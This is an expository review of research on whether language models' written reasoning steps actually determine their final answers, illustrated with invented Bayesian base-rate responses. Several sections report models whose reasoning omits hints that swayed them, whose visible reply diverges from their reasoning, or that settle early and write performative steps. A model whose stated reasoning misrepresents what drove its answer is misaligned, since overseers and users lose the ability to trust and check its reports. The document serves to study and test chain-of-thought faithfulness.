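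A model might calculate an unusual posterior correctly and then replace it with a more familiar percentage, but this is conjecture. A researcher could test it by writing base-rate problems in pairs, one with a common-looking answer such as 90% and one with an answer such as 23.4%, and counting mismatches between the steps and the final answer in each. None of these studies did so. The effect might be weaker than in the cipher task, because the last line of a Bayesian calculation contains the whole answer, whereas in the cipher task the model has to assemble it from seven separate lines.

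### Five causes of a mismatch

The model responses in this part are invented. Unless stated otherwise, they concern a condition that affects 2% of people and a test that detects 75% of cases and gives a false positive for 5% of healthy people. The posterior probability of having the condition after a positive test is 0.015 / (0.015 + 0.049) = 23.4%.

A model can make a mistake in the last calculation. For example, it correctly gets 0.234, then subtracts it from 1 and answers 76.6%, which is the chance that the person is healthy. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted*, Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found real cases in which a model calculated correctly but chose the wrong option because it mishandled a decimal point or a unit.

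A model can calculate one result and then give a more familiar answer instead. Here it gets 0.234 but answers 75%, the test's detection rate, because people often give that rate as the answer to this kind of question. This is like writing STAY after decoding S, T, A and Z. On a problem whose posterior really was 75%, the same tendency could produce the right answer after faulty steps.

A model that has memorized the answer to a specific problem can give that answer even when its steps are wrong. Suppose a model has often seen the original disease problem, with its 1% base rate, 90% detection rate and 10% false positives. It leaves out the base rate, computes 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%, and then answers 8.33%. The answer is right, but it doesn't follow from the steps. If the user raises the base rate to 2%, the correct posterior becomes 15.5% and the memorized answer is wrong.

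Mang and colleagues looked for signs of such recall in a small model solving math problems. They made the model answer without steps and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems on which the model had earlier jumped to the right result without a valid derivation, compared with 63% of the problems on which its solution had been faulty in other ways. This fits the idea that the model remembered the answers but doesn't prove it, since some answers may just be easier to guess.

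Two errors can also cancel. In the 2% problem, a model confuses the ill and healthy people who test positive and computes 0.049 / 0.064 = 76.6% as the chance of being ill. It then misreads the question as asking for the chance of being healthy, subtracts from 100%, and gets the correct answer, 23.4%. Mang and colleagues give an example from a competition problem that asked for the numerator plus the denominator of a probability. The correct probability was 7/22 and the model got 9/20, but both fractions give 29, so its final answer was right.

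Coarse answer options hide errors that an exact answer would expose. For example, a model choosing between 2%, 25%, 75% and 95% might wrongly divide the true positives by the false-positive rate, get 0.015 / 0.05 = 30%, and still pick the correct option, 25%, because it is the closest. When Avena and colleagues replaced multiple-choice questions with open ones, accuracy fell, partly because the models no longer had hints from the options.

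Multiple-choice options can make a model's reasoning look worse or better than it is. Song and colleagues had people grade the reasoning and a program check the chosen option on 300 school mathematics problems. When the right option was always "Something else", GPT-3.5 reasoned correctly on 80% of the problems but chose the right option on only 17%. When the right answer to a true-or-false question was always "true", Google's Gemma 7B chose it 98% of the time but reasoned correctly only 57%.

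We often can't tell from a single response which cause was at work. A model that calculates 0.234 and answers 75% may have switched to a familiar figure, or it may have misread the question. Repeating the question with different numbers can help. If the answer follows the detection rate each time, a misreading or a general habit is more likely than a random slip.

### Recomputing the answer from the steps

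For a problem with a formula, a user can check a response in four stages:

1. Extract the quantities that the model used in its steps, such as the base rate, the detection rate and the false-positive rate.
2. Recompute the answer from those quantities with a calculator or a short program.
3. Compare the result with the answer the model stated, allowing for rounding.
4. Check each step, starting with whether the extracted quantities match the question.

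The quantities should come from the steps rather than the question, because the recomputation is meant to show whether the answer follows from the steps. Recomputing from the question shows only whether the answer is right. The table shows the procedure applied to four invented responses to the 2% problem.

| Base rate, detection rate and false-positive rate in the steps | Recomputed answer | Stated answer | Result |
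|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 75%, 5% | 23.4% | 76.6% | The quantities are right, but the answer doesn't follow |
| 2%, 75%, 25% | 5.8% | 23.4% | The answer is right, but it doesn't follow from the steps |
| 20%, 75%, 5% | 78.9% | 78.9% | The answer follows, but the base rate is wrong |
| 2%, 75%, 5% | 23.4% | 23.4% | The numbers agree, so any remaining fault is in the reasoning |

The last row could be a perfect solution or the one with two errors that cancel out, and a reader can tell which only by reading the steps. Someone who checked only the final answer would accept both the second and fourth responses.

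Leaving out a needed quantity is itself an error. *DIAG* (2026) describes a problem in which machine A makes 60% of a factory's items and machine B makes 40%. Defects occur in 5% of A's items and 3% of B's. When asked for the probability that a defective item came from A, a model ignored the production shares and answered 5 / (5 + 3) = 5/8, or 62.5%. The correct answer is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.012) = 5/7, or 71.4%. A user could detect this error by looking for the production shares in the model's calculation.

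The model checked its work by confirming that 5/8 + 3/8 = 1. But the shares of any total add up to 1, so this check would pass even if the answer were wrong. Changing the problem is a better test. If machine A makes only 1% of the items, the model's method still gives 62.5%, while the correct answer is 1.7%.

A second model can do the comparison in the third stage when there are too many responses to read. *AutoRubric* (2025) prompts a model to check only whether the conclusion of the reasoning matches the final answer, and to accept reasonable approximations. This is easier than judging the reasoning. The check would catch Bard's omission of letter 3, but not a wrong base rate that the original model used consistently.

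Forecasts rarely have a full formula, but a user can recompute parts of them by hand. Suppose a model gives a bill a 60% chance of reaching a vote and a 50% chance of passing if it does, then forecasts a 45% chance that it will pass. The first two figures imply 30%. There may be a reason for the higher forecast, but the steps should include it. If the steps contain no numbers, the user can ask for the main probabilities and how they were combined, though the model may then produce figures that fit its earlier forecast.

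Recomputing an answer can't show whether the model calculated it or remembered it. It also can't confirm a figure that supposedly came from a simulation unless the user runs the simulation.

### Errors made by the people and models who grade steps

Graders may apply stricter or looser standards to each step, so they could report different rates of mismatch between steps and answers for the same responses. In mathematics, a step usually has to follow strictly from what came before. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) uses a looser rule for medical cases, because a diagnosis often rests on probabilities. It counts a step as valid if it is defensible on the evidence available at that point. By this standard, "the rash makes measles more likely" can be a sound step even if the patient turns out not to have measles.

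In the study by Song and colleagues, three trained students each graded the reasoning of different models, and the lead author checked some of their grades. This keeps the grading of any one model consistent, but differences between models could partly come from differences in how the students graded. Mang and colleagues used four annotators with advanced mathematical training, but still discarded four problems because the annotators found them too hard or were unsure about the solutions. The researchers also warn that o4-mini often wrote very short solutions, which made its reasoning hard to judge and may have raised the number counted as faulty.

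Model graders are cheaper, but they make errors of their own. Mang and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgements with human judgements on 859 solutions in which small models had reached the right answer. Gemini missed only 9 of the 304 solutions that people found faulty, but it also flagged 93 of the 555 that people considered sound.

What a flag from such a grader means depends on the base rate. In that sample, 35% of the solutions were faulty, and 295 of Gemini's 388 flags, or 76%, were correct. Suppose only 5% of a better model's right answers have faulty steps and the grader's error rates stay the same. The chance that a flagged solution is really faulty is then

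0.05 × 0.970 / (0.05 × 0.970 + 0.95 × 0.168) = 23%.

About three flags in four would be false alarms. A user who counted flags would estimate that 21% of the solutions were faulty, four times the true rate. Before reporting a mismatch rate based on a model grader, researchers should have people check a sample of the flags. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) did this for 90 solutions with right answers, sorting the flagged steps into real errors and non-errors, such as legitimate assumptions.

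Skill at solving problems doesn't make a model good at finding errors. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models had trouble locating the first mistake in a student's solution even when they were given a correct one. The two solutions often took different routes, so their steps didn't match. Giving the model a corrected version of the student's own solution helped much more. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) reports that model graders also do worse on real students' reasoning than on model-written reasoning, possibly because students' mistakes are less predictable. A grader's accuracy on one kind of text may therefore not carry over to another.

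A persuasive chain of thought may mislead a model grader. Avena and colleagues added a wrong answer to their probability problems, presented as the user's suggestion. Relative to its original level, accuracy fell by 11% when the suggestion was a bare answer, by 7% when it came with a flawed argument written by the researchers, and by 34% when the argument came from another model's mistaken response. The models were solving problems, not grading, but a grader reads the same sort of argument, so it seems sensible to have the grader solve the problem before it sees the response.

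Some automatic methods rate steps indirectly, by whether they lead to right final answers. Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024) show in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* that this can give faulty steps good ratings. The problem can be large. In the cipher results, 55 of GPT-4's 70 right answers for common words with a shift of 13 came after faulty steps.

Ton and colleagues instead measure how much each step helps to predict the right answer. They train a second model to predict that answer from an unfinished chain, and calculate the gain from step j:

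gain = ln P(right answer | steps up to j) − ln P(right answer | steps up to j − 1)

If a step raises the predicted probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is ln(0.6/0.2) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. A gain of zero or less suggests the step is wrong or irrelevant. The method needs problems with known answers, so it is more useful for testing a model in advance than for checking a new forecast.

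Graders should score the steps and the answer separately, because a single overall mark hides a mismatch between them. *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?* (2026) uses a model grader for statistics problems, with separate marks from 0 to 5 for the correctness of the solution, the explanation of the steps and the quality of the reasoning. For a base-rate problem, a program can redo the calculation, so the grader only has to judge whether the model chose the right quantities and combined them for a valid reason.

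## Testing whether the answer depends on the written steps

Researchers can only tell whether the written steps produced the answer by changing something and checking whether the answer changes. Sound steps and a correct answer don't show this, and neither does recomputing the answer.

### Two kinds of intervention

Two models could give identical responses to the disease problem, writing 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099) and answering 8.33%, even if one did the division and the other used a memorized answer.

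One way to test whether a model uses the written steps or relies on memory is to keep the question fixed, edit the steps and have the model complete the answer. For example, changing the false positives in the steps from 0.099 to 0.019 changes the result to 0.009 / 0.028 = 32.1%. The model should then answer 32.1% if it uses the steps, but still answer 8.33% if it relies on memory.

The other way is to keep the steps fixed and change the instruction, for example by adding "I think the answer is 90%". If the steps alone determine the answer, it should stay at 8.33%.

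However, a model that still answers 8.33% after the edit may have answered without using the steps, or it may have used them and corrected the error. Another common test is to cut the chain of thought short, but this changes the length of the reasoning as well as its content. To control for length, *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models deciding whether to intervene, compared the full chain with one cut off halfway and one where neutral text of the same length replaced the missing reasoning. With this control, the content of the reasoning had a measurable but modest influence on the decisions.

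### Four patterns of dependence

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, used both kinds of intervention on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models, all of which are now old. They looked for four patterns:

- **Chain:** the instruction affects the steps, and only the steps affect the answer.
- **Common cause:** the instruction affects both the steps and the answer, but the steps don't affect the answer.
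- **Full connection:** the instruction and the steps both affect the answer.
- **Isolation:** neither affects the answer, which may come straight from the question or from chance.

Bao and colleagues call it reasoning when a model follows the causal chain, meaning its answer depends on the written steps. They call the common-cause pattern explaining, because the model writes steps to go with an answer it was already likely to give.

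The researchers supplied correct steps on four of their six tasks and corrupted steps on all six. To corrupt the steps, they replaced numbers with random digits in mathematics and negated the last third of the statements in logic. They changed the instruction either by having GPT-4 rewrite it for a role, such as a chef or a detective, or by adding a sentence that suggested a wrong answer. They measured each effect as the change in accuracy and considered it statistically significant if the p-value was below 0.01.

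The table gives GPT-3.5's accuracy in percent on three of the tasks. In the last two rows, the model's own steps stayed the same while the instruction changed.

| Condition | Addition | Multiplication | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 78.2 | 45.4 | 74.2 |
| Correct steps | 76.8 | 63.8 | 100 |
| Corrupted steps | 76.4 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Reworded instruction | 53.2 | 48.8 | 74.2 |
| Suggested wrong answer | 22.8 | 41.2 | 74.6 |

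On word problems, the answers depended on the written steps. Every answer was right when the steps were correct, and nearly every answer was wrong when they were corrupted, while changing the instruction had almost no effect. On addition, corrupting the steps made little difference, but suggesting a wrong answer lowered accuracy by 55 points.

GPT-3.5 didn't need written steps to add six-digit numbers. It got 96% of the sums right when it answered directly and only 67% when it wrote out the digits one column at a time.

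On multiplication, corrupted steps reduced accuracy to zero, so the answers clearly depended on the steps. But correct steps raised accuracy only to 63.8%, because the model often failed to collect the partial products or add them up correctly.

Part of the contrast may be due to how much work the model has left after writing the steps. The last line of a word problem's solution usually contains the answer, so the model only has to copy it, while in column addition it has to assemble the total from separate digits. A Bayesian calculation that ends in 0.0833 is more like the word problem, which suggests that its answer would depend on the steps, but Bao and colleagues did not test such a calculation.

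The results also depend on how the steps are corrupted. When Bao and colleagues negated statements near the beginning or middle of a logical argument, the answers barely changed. When they swapped names or reordered the steps, the model typically disregarded the edited reasoning and started a new line of reasoning. Tests using only these edits would have shown the answer depending much less on the written steps.

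### Dependence and mismatches

Bao and colleagues also counted the responses in which the steps were correct but the answer was wrong, or the reverse. For addition and multiplication, they compared the model's equations with a standard solution. For the other tasks, which included the logic question sets FOLIO, ProofWriter and LogiQA, two of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand.

| Task | GPT-3.5 pattern | GPT-3.5 mismatches | GPT-4 pattern | GPT-4 mismatches |
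|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | Chain | 0% | Chain | 0% |
| FOLIO | Chain | 12.5% | Isolation | 7.0% |
| Multiplication | Full connection | 44.4% | Chain | 17.8% |
| ProofWriter | Full connection | 28.0% | Full connection | 6.0% |
| LogiQA | Full connection | 12.5% | Isolation | 1.0% |
| Addition | Common cause | 64.8% | Common cause | 74.4% |

Mismatches were most common on addition, where the steps had no measurable effect on the answer. All of these mismatches were right answers after faulty steps. GPT-4 got 99.8% of the six-digit sums right, but only about a quarter of its responses had correct steps. Some of those faults may be harmless, because checking equations against a standard solution could penalise an unusual way of writing a carry.

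In multiplication, nearly all the mismatches were the reverse, with correct steps and a wrong answer. This can happen even when the answer depends on the steps, because the model can make a mistake when it combines them, as GPT-4 did in the cipher task.

A low mismatch rate doesn't show that the answer depends on the steps. On LogiQA, GPT-4's steps and answer were both right or both wrong in 99% of responses, yet changing the steps had no statistically significant effect on its accuracy. GPT-4 was much more accurate than GPT-3.5 overall, but each model followed its steps on only two of the six tasks.

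### The effect of examples and post-training

Adding solved examples to the prompt made GPT-3.5's answers depend more on the steps and less on the wording of the instruction. Averaged over the six tasks, changing the steps moved accuracy by 20.8 points without examples and 25.1 points with two. Changing the instruction moved it by 12.2 points without examples and 5.9 with two. Using four or eight examples gave similar results. Adding examples raised accuracy by less than three points.

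Post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, made the answer depend less on the written steps. Bao and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B with the same four examples in the prompt. The effect of the steps was 20.4 points in the raw model, 17.9 after training on example responses and 13.8 after further training on human preferences. The preference training also had a benefit, reducing the influence of the instruction from 15.6 points to 6.6.

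These versions of Mistral date from 2023. The result may not hold for current reasoning models, which are trained differently, often with rewards for a correct answer at the end of a long chain of thought.

### Changing one number in a reasoning model's first step

Newer evidence shows that answers can depend heavily on the steps. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two small reasoning models on competition mathematics in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*. They took a correct solution the model had written earlier, removed the sentences that gave the final answer, and put the rest at the start of a new chain of thought. In a second version, they changed the result left in the working by 1 or 10. The model then continued reasoning from the word "Alternatively".

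A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 got 94.8% of the problems right with the correct start and 28.5% with the altered number. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 71.4% to 37.0%. Both models wrote hundreds or thousands more tokens after the altered step, so they had plenty of opportunity to find the mistake.

The drop reflects both the harm from the wrong number and the loss of help from the correct start, which contained the right result for the model to copy. Liao and colleagues separately found that a flawed first step lowered the performance of eight reasoning models by at most 11.4%.

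### Estimating when a model settles on an answer

A model might also decide early and then keep writing. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for this in nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on seven sets of mathematics, logic, planning and knowledge questions. Their method has four stages:

1. Split the chain of thought into steps.
2. At the end of each step, take the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, and convert them into probabilities for the next token.
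3. Look up the probability of the correct answer's token, and count the model as settled if it is above 0.3.
4. Check whether the text so far has stated the correct answer.

A step is aligned if the model has settled on an answer and that answer has appeared in the text, or if neither has happened yet. On average, 61.9% of steps were aligned.

In one example, the correct answer had a probability of 0.97 after the first step. The model then wrote ten more steps calculating the average speeds of five runners. The arithmetic was correct, but the probability never moved by more than 0.03.

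Li and colleagues sorted 168,302 mismatches between the estimate and the text into five overlapping types. The most common type, which made up 58.0% of the mismatches, was a step that barely changed the probability of the answer. They interpret these as steps written after the model had settled on an answer.

To test whether such steps matter, the researchers replaced one of them with text of the same length from another response and had the model answer again. Across 1,733 responses, this lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which is no real difference. Replacing a neighbouring step lowered it by 2.0 points, and replacing a random step lowered it by 2.1. The steps after settling contributed less, but the difference was small because the models could usually do without any single step.

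Cutting the chain short gave more mixed results. On logic puzzles, accuracy was 8 points higher when the chain stopped at a step of this type than when it stopped at a neighbouring step. On competition mathematics and hard science questions, the choice between these stopping points made no difference, which suggests that the models were still using their written steps on those questions.

### What the estimate can miss

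The estimate tracks only the probability of the correct answer. If a model's answer to the disease problem is already fixed at 90% before it writes a page of justification, the probability it assigns to the correct answer, 8.33%, stays low and the model seems undecided throughout. The method therefore misses early commitments to a wrong answer, which users would most want to know about.

It also works best for answers that fit in one token, such as an option letter. A percentage may take several tokens, and a high probability for "8" could be the start of 8.33%, 80% or 83.3%.

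Sometimes the estimate lags behind the reasoning. In one mathematics problem, the estimate stayed at zero after a model proved that an expression could not be smaller than 16. It rose to 1 at the next step, when the model wrote that the minimum was 16.

The 58% figure can also include steps where the text has already named the answer but the estimate is still low. The rule behind it requires the estimate and the text to disagree and the probability to change by less than 0.02, but it doesn't require the probability to be high. About 85% of the steps counted came from responses in which the model had not settled on an answer two or more steps before the text stated it, which is hard to reconcile with the model deciding early and then continuing to write at length. But in a closer check of 314 responses, the average probability at these steps was 0.85, so Li and colleagues' interpretation fits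 that smaller sample.

### Removing evidence from a forecast

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, intervened on forecasts from models trained for forecasting. These models read news articles, reason in steps, and give a short answer with a probability that it is right.

In the first test, they removed one article at a time and compared the probability and the reasoning with the originals. Removing an article moved the probability by more than 5 percentage points in 460 of 1,303 cases. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it would between two runs of the same prompt. A user who read the reasoning in those 107 cases would have had no sign that the article mattered.

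That share may be too high, because the researchers averaged only three responses per prompt and some of the shifts were probably due to chance. They also measured changes in the reasoning by comparing words and characters, which could miss a small but important edit.

The second test added a misleading article written by another model. The forecaster accepted the article and cited it on 81.2% of 489 questions. It mentioned the article but resisted it on 14.7%, and was swayed without mentioning it on 2.5%. The reasoning was therefore a good guide to the influence of a planted article, and a better one than it was for ordinary articles.

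A third test had a larger forecaster answer without reasoning. On 67% of the main test questions, the model's direct answer matched the answer it gave most often after reasoning. Its average confidence was nearly the same with or without reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across questions. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points, and when the direct answer was wrong, the model usually repeated it after reasoning.

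In Finlay and colleagues' flu problem, by contrast, a failed equation made the model less confident. Working through a forecast rarely exposes such a contradiction, so there is less reason for the answer to change.

### Hints that the response leaves out

Researchers can also add a hint to the question and check whether the response mentions using it. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 open reasoning models on questions with six kinds of misleading hint, such as a user's opinion or a claim about how the answer would be graded. On average, the hints caused between 20.2% and 44.6% of a model's answers to change to the suggested option.

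*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that matched the hint in the same experiment, and reported that the model's reasoning diverged from the answer shown to the user in 55.4% of them. The rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. A user who sees only the final reply may therefore get a different account from someone who can read the reasoning.

Reasoning can also leave out a hint. Li and colleagues cite earlier work that found such omissions, including a 2025 study of reasoning models by Chen and colleagues. The forecaster that cited planted articles is a partial exception. This may be because its task was to discuss the articles, whereas a hint about the grading doesn't belong in an argument.

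### Implied and stated probabilities

A model's choice of words can imply a probability that conflicts with the one the model states. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024) compared implied and stated probabilities in ten open models.

One problem concerns Sam, a healthcare worker. The prompt gives the share of healthcare workers who are in surgical wards (18%) and the rates of three conditions. Combining the two groups gives the chance that Sam has each condition.

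| Condition | In surgical wards | Elsewhere | Chance for Sam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnout | 8% | 16% | 14.6% |
| Anxiety | 13% | 10% | 10.5% |
| Depression | 7% | 5% | 5.4% |

When Llama 3.3 70B had to choose the probability that Sam has anxiety from a list, it assigned 99.96% probability to the correct option, which was 11%. When it then had to complete a sentence naming Sam's most likely condition, it assigned 99.08% probability to "anxiety", although burnout is more likely. In the explanation after that answer, it calculated 14.56% for burnout and 10.54% for anxiety, but still concluded that anxiety was the most likely.

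The ten models often answered multiple-choice questions of this kind correctly, but they rarely favoured the most likely diagnosis when they completed the sentence. They also had trouble with simpler cases. When told that options A and B were equally likely, the models gave A a probability between 72% and 99%.

The models wrote no steps before completing the sentence, so this did not test whether answers follow from written steps. The comparison in Sam's case is also uneven, since one question is about the probability of a single condition and the other requires comparing three. But it shows why a user should ask for the calculation before the conclusion. Mondal and colleagues' model had already chosen anxiety when it did the calculation, and the correct figures did not change its conclusion.

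### What a model's activations tracked

Guiomar and colleagues recorded the activations of gpt-oss-20b, an open model and one of those that played their button game, in 50 games at low reasoning effort and 50 at high effort. At either setting, simple statistical models could predict from these activations which button it would press. But a predictor fitted at one setting failed at the other, so the activations represented the choice differently depending on the effort.

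The researchers then followed one game in which the evidence first favoured button C and shifted to button A around round 11. At high effort, the activations moved away from the pattern for choosing C at round 12 and settled on the pattern for A from round 14. At low effort, they stayed near the pattern for C throughout. A separate behavioural model, fitted only to the player's choices, had predicted this difference.

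This suggests that the model's internal representations changed along with the longer reasoning. However, this is a correlation in a single example game, and Guiomar and colleagues did not alter the activations or the steps to see whether the choice changed. The recordings also came from the last five tokens of reasoning in each round, where the text may already have named the button.

### Steps can help without being a full record

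Steps can improve an answer even if they don't report everything that influenced it. In Li and colleagues' tests, five models averaged 27.0% accuracy with direct answers and 68.6% with steps. On a planning task, they got almost nothing right without steps and more than 94% with them, even though the estimated point at which they settled on an answer matched the text poorly. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) also reports evidence that the benefit comes from the content of the steps rather than their length.

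For a base-rate problem, it may not matter much if the written steps leave out some of the model's reasoning. The user can check the steps, and a correct calculation supports 8.33% whether or not the model used it. The recomputation check is enough for someone who only needs the right number.

Users can't recompute most of a forecast. The reasoning might cite a poll and an economic report when an old rumour in the prompt moved the probability by ten points. Users can't discount the rumour if they don't know it had an effect. It is better to test a doubtful item by deleting it and asking again in several new conversations. If the average forecast changes, the item affected it, whatever the reasoning says.

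### Which tests cover probability judgements

The table shows where researchers have run each test in the studies discussed here.

| Test | Probability judgements | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the steps and keep the question | None | Arithmetic, word problems, logic, competition mathematics |
| Change the instruction and keep the steps | None | Arithmetic, word problems, logic |
| Add or remove information and compare the reasoning | Forecasts | Multiple-choice questions with hints |
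| Estimate whether the model settles early | Forecasts | Mathematics, logic, planning, knowledge |
| Compare activations with behaviour | Forecasts, button game | Mathematics |

Avena and colleagues came close to the second test when they added wrong suggestions to probability problems. But the models wrote new steps each time, so a suggestion could have changed the answer by changing the steps. Studies of anchoring do half of the third test, but they don't check whether the reasoning mentions the anchor.

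The most obvious missing experiment would edit the steps of a Bayesian calculation. A researcher could take base-rate problems, change the result of one multiplication in a correct chain of thought, and have the model answer without writing any more steps. The share of answers that follow from the altered result would show how often the model uses its written steps. If the model sometimes recalls answers instead of using the steps, the change should have less effect on problems with familiar textbook numbers.
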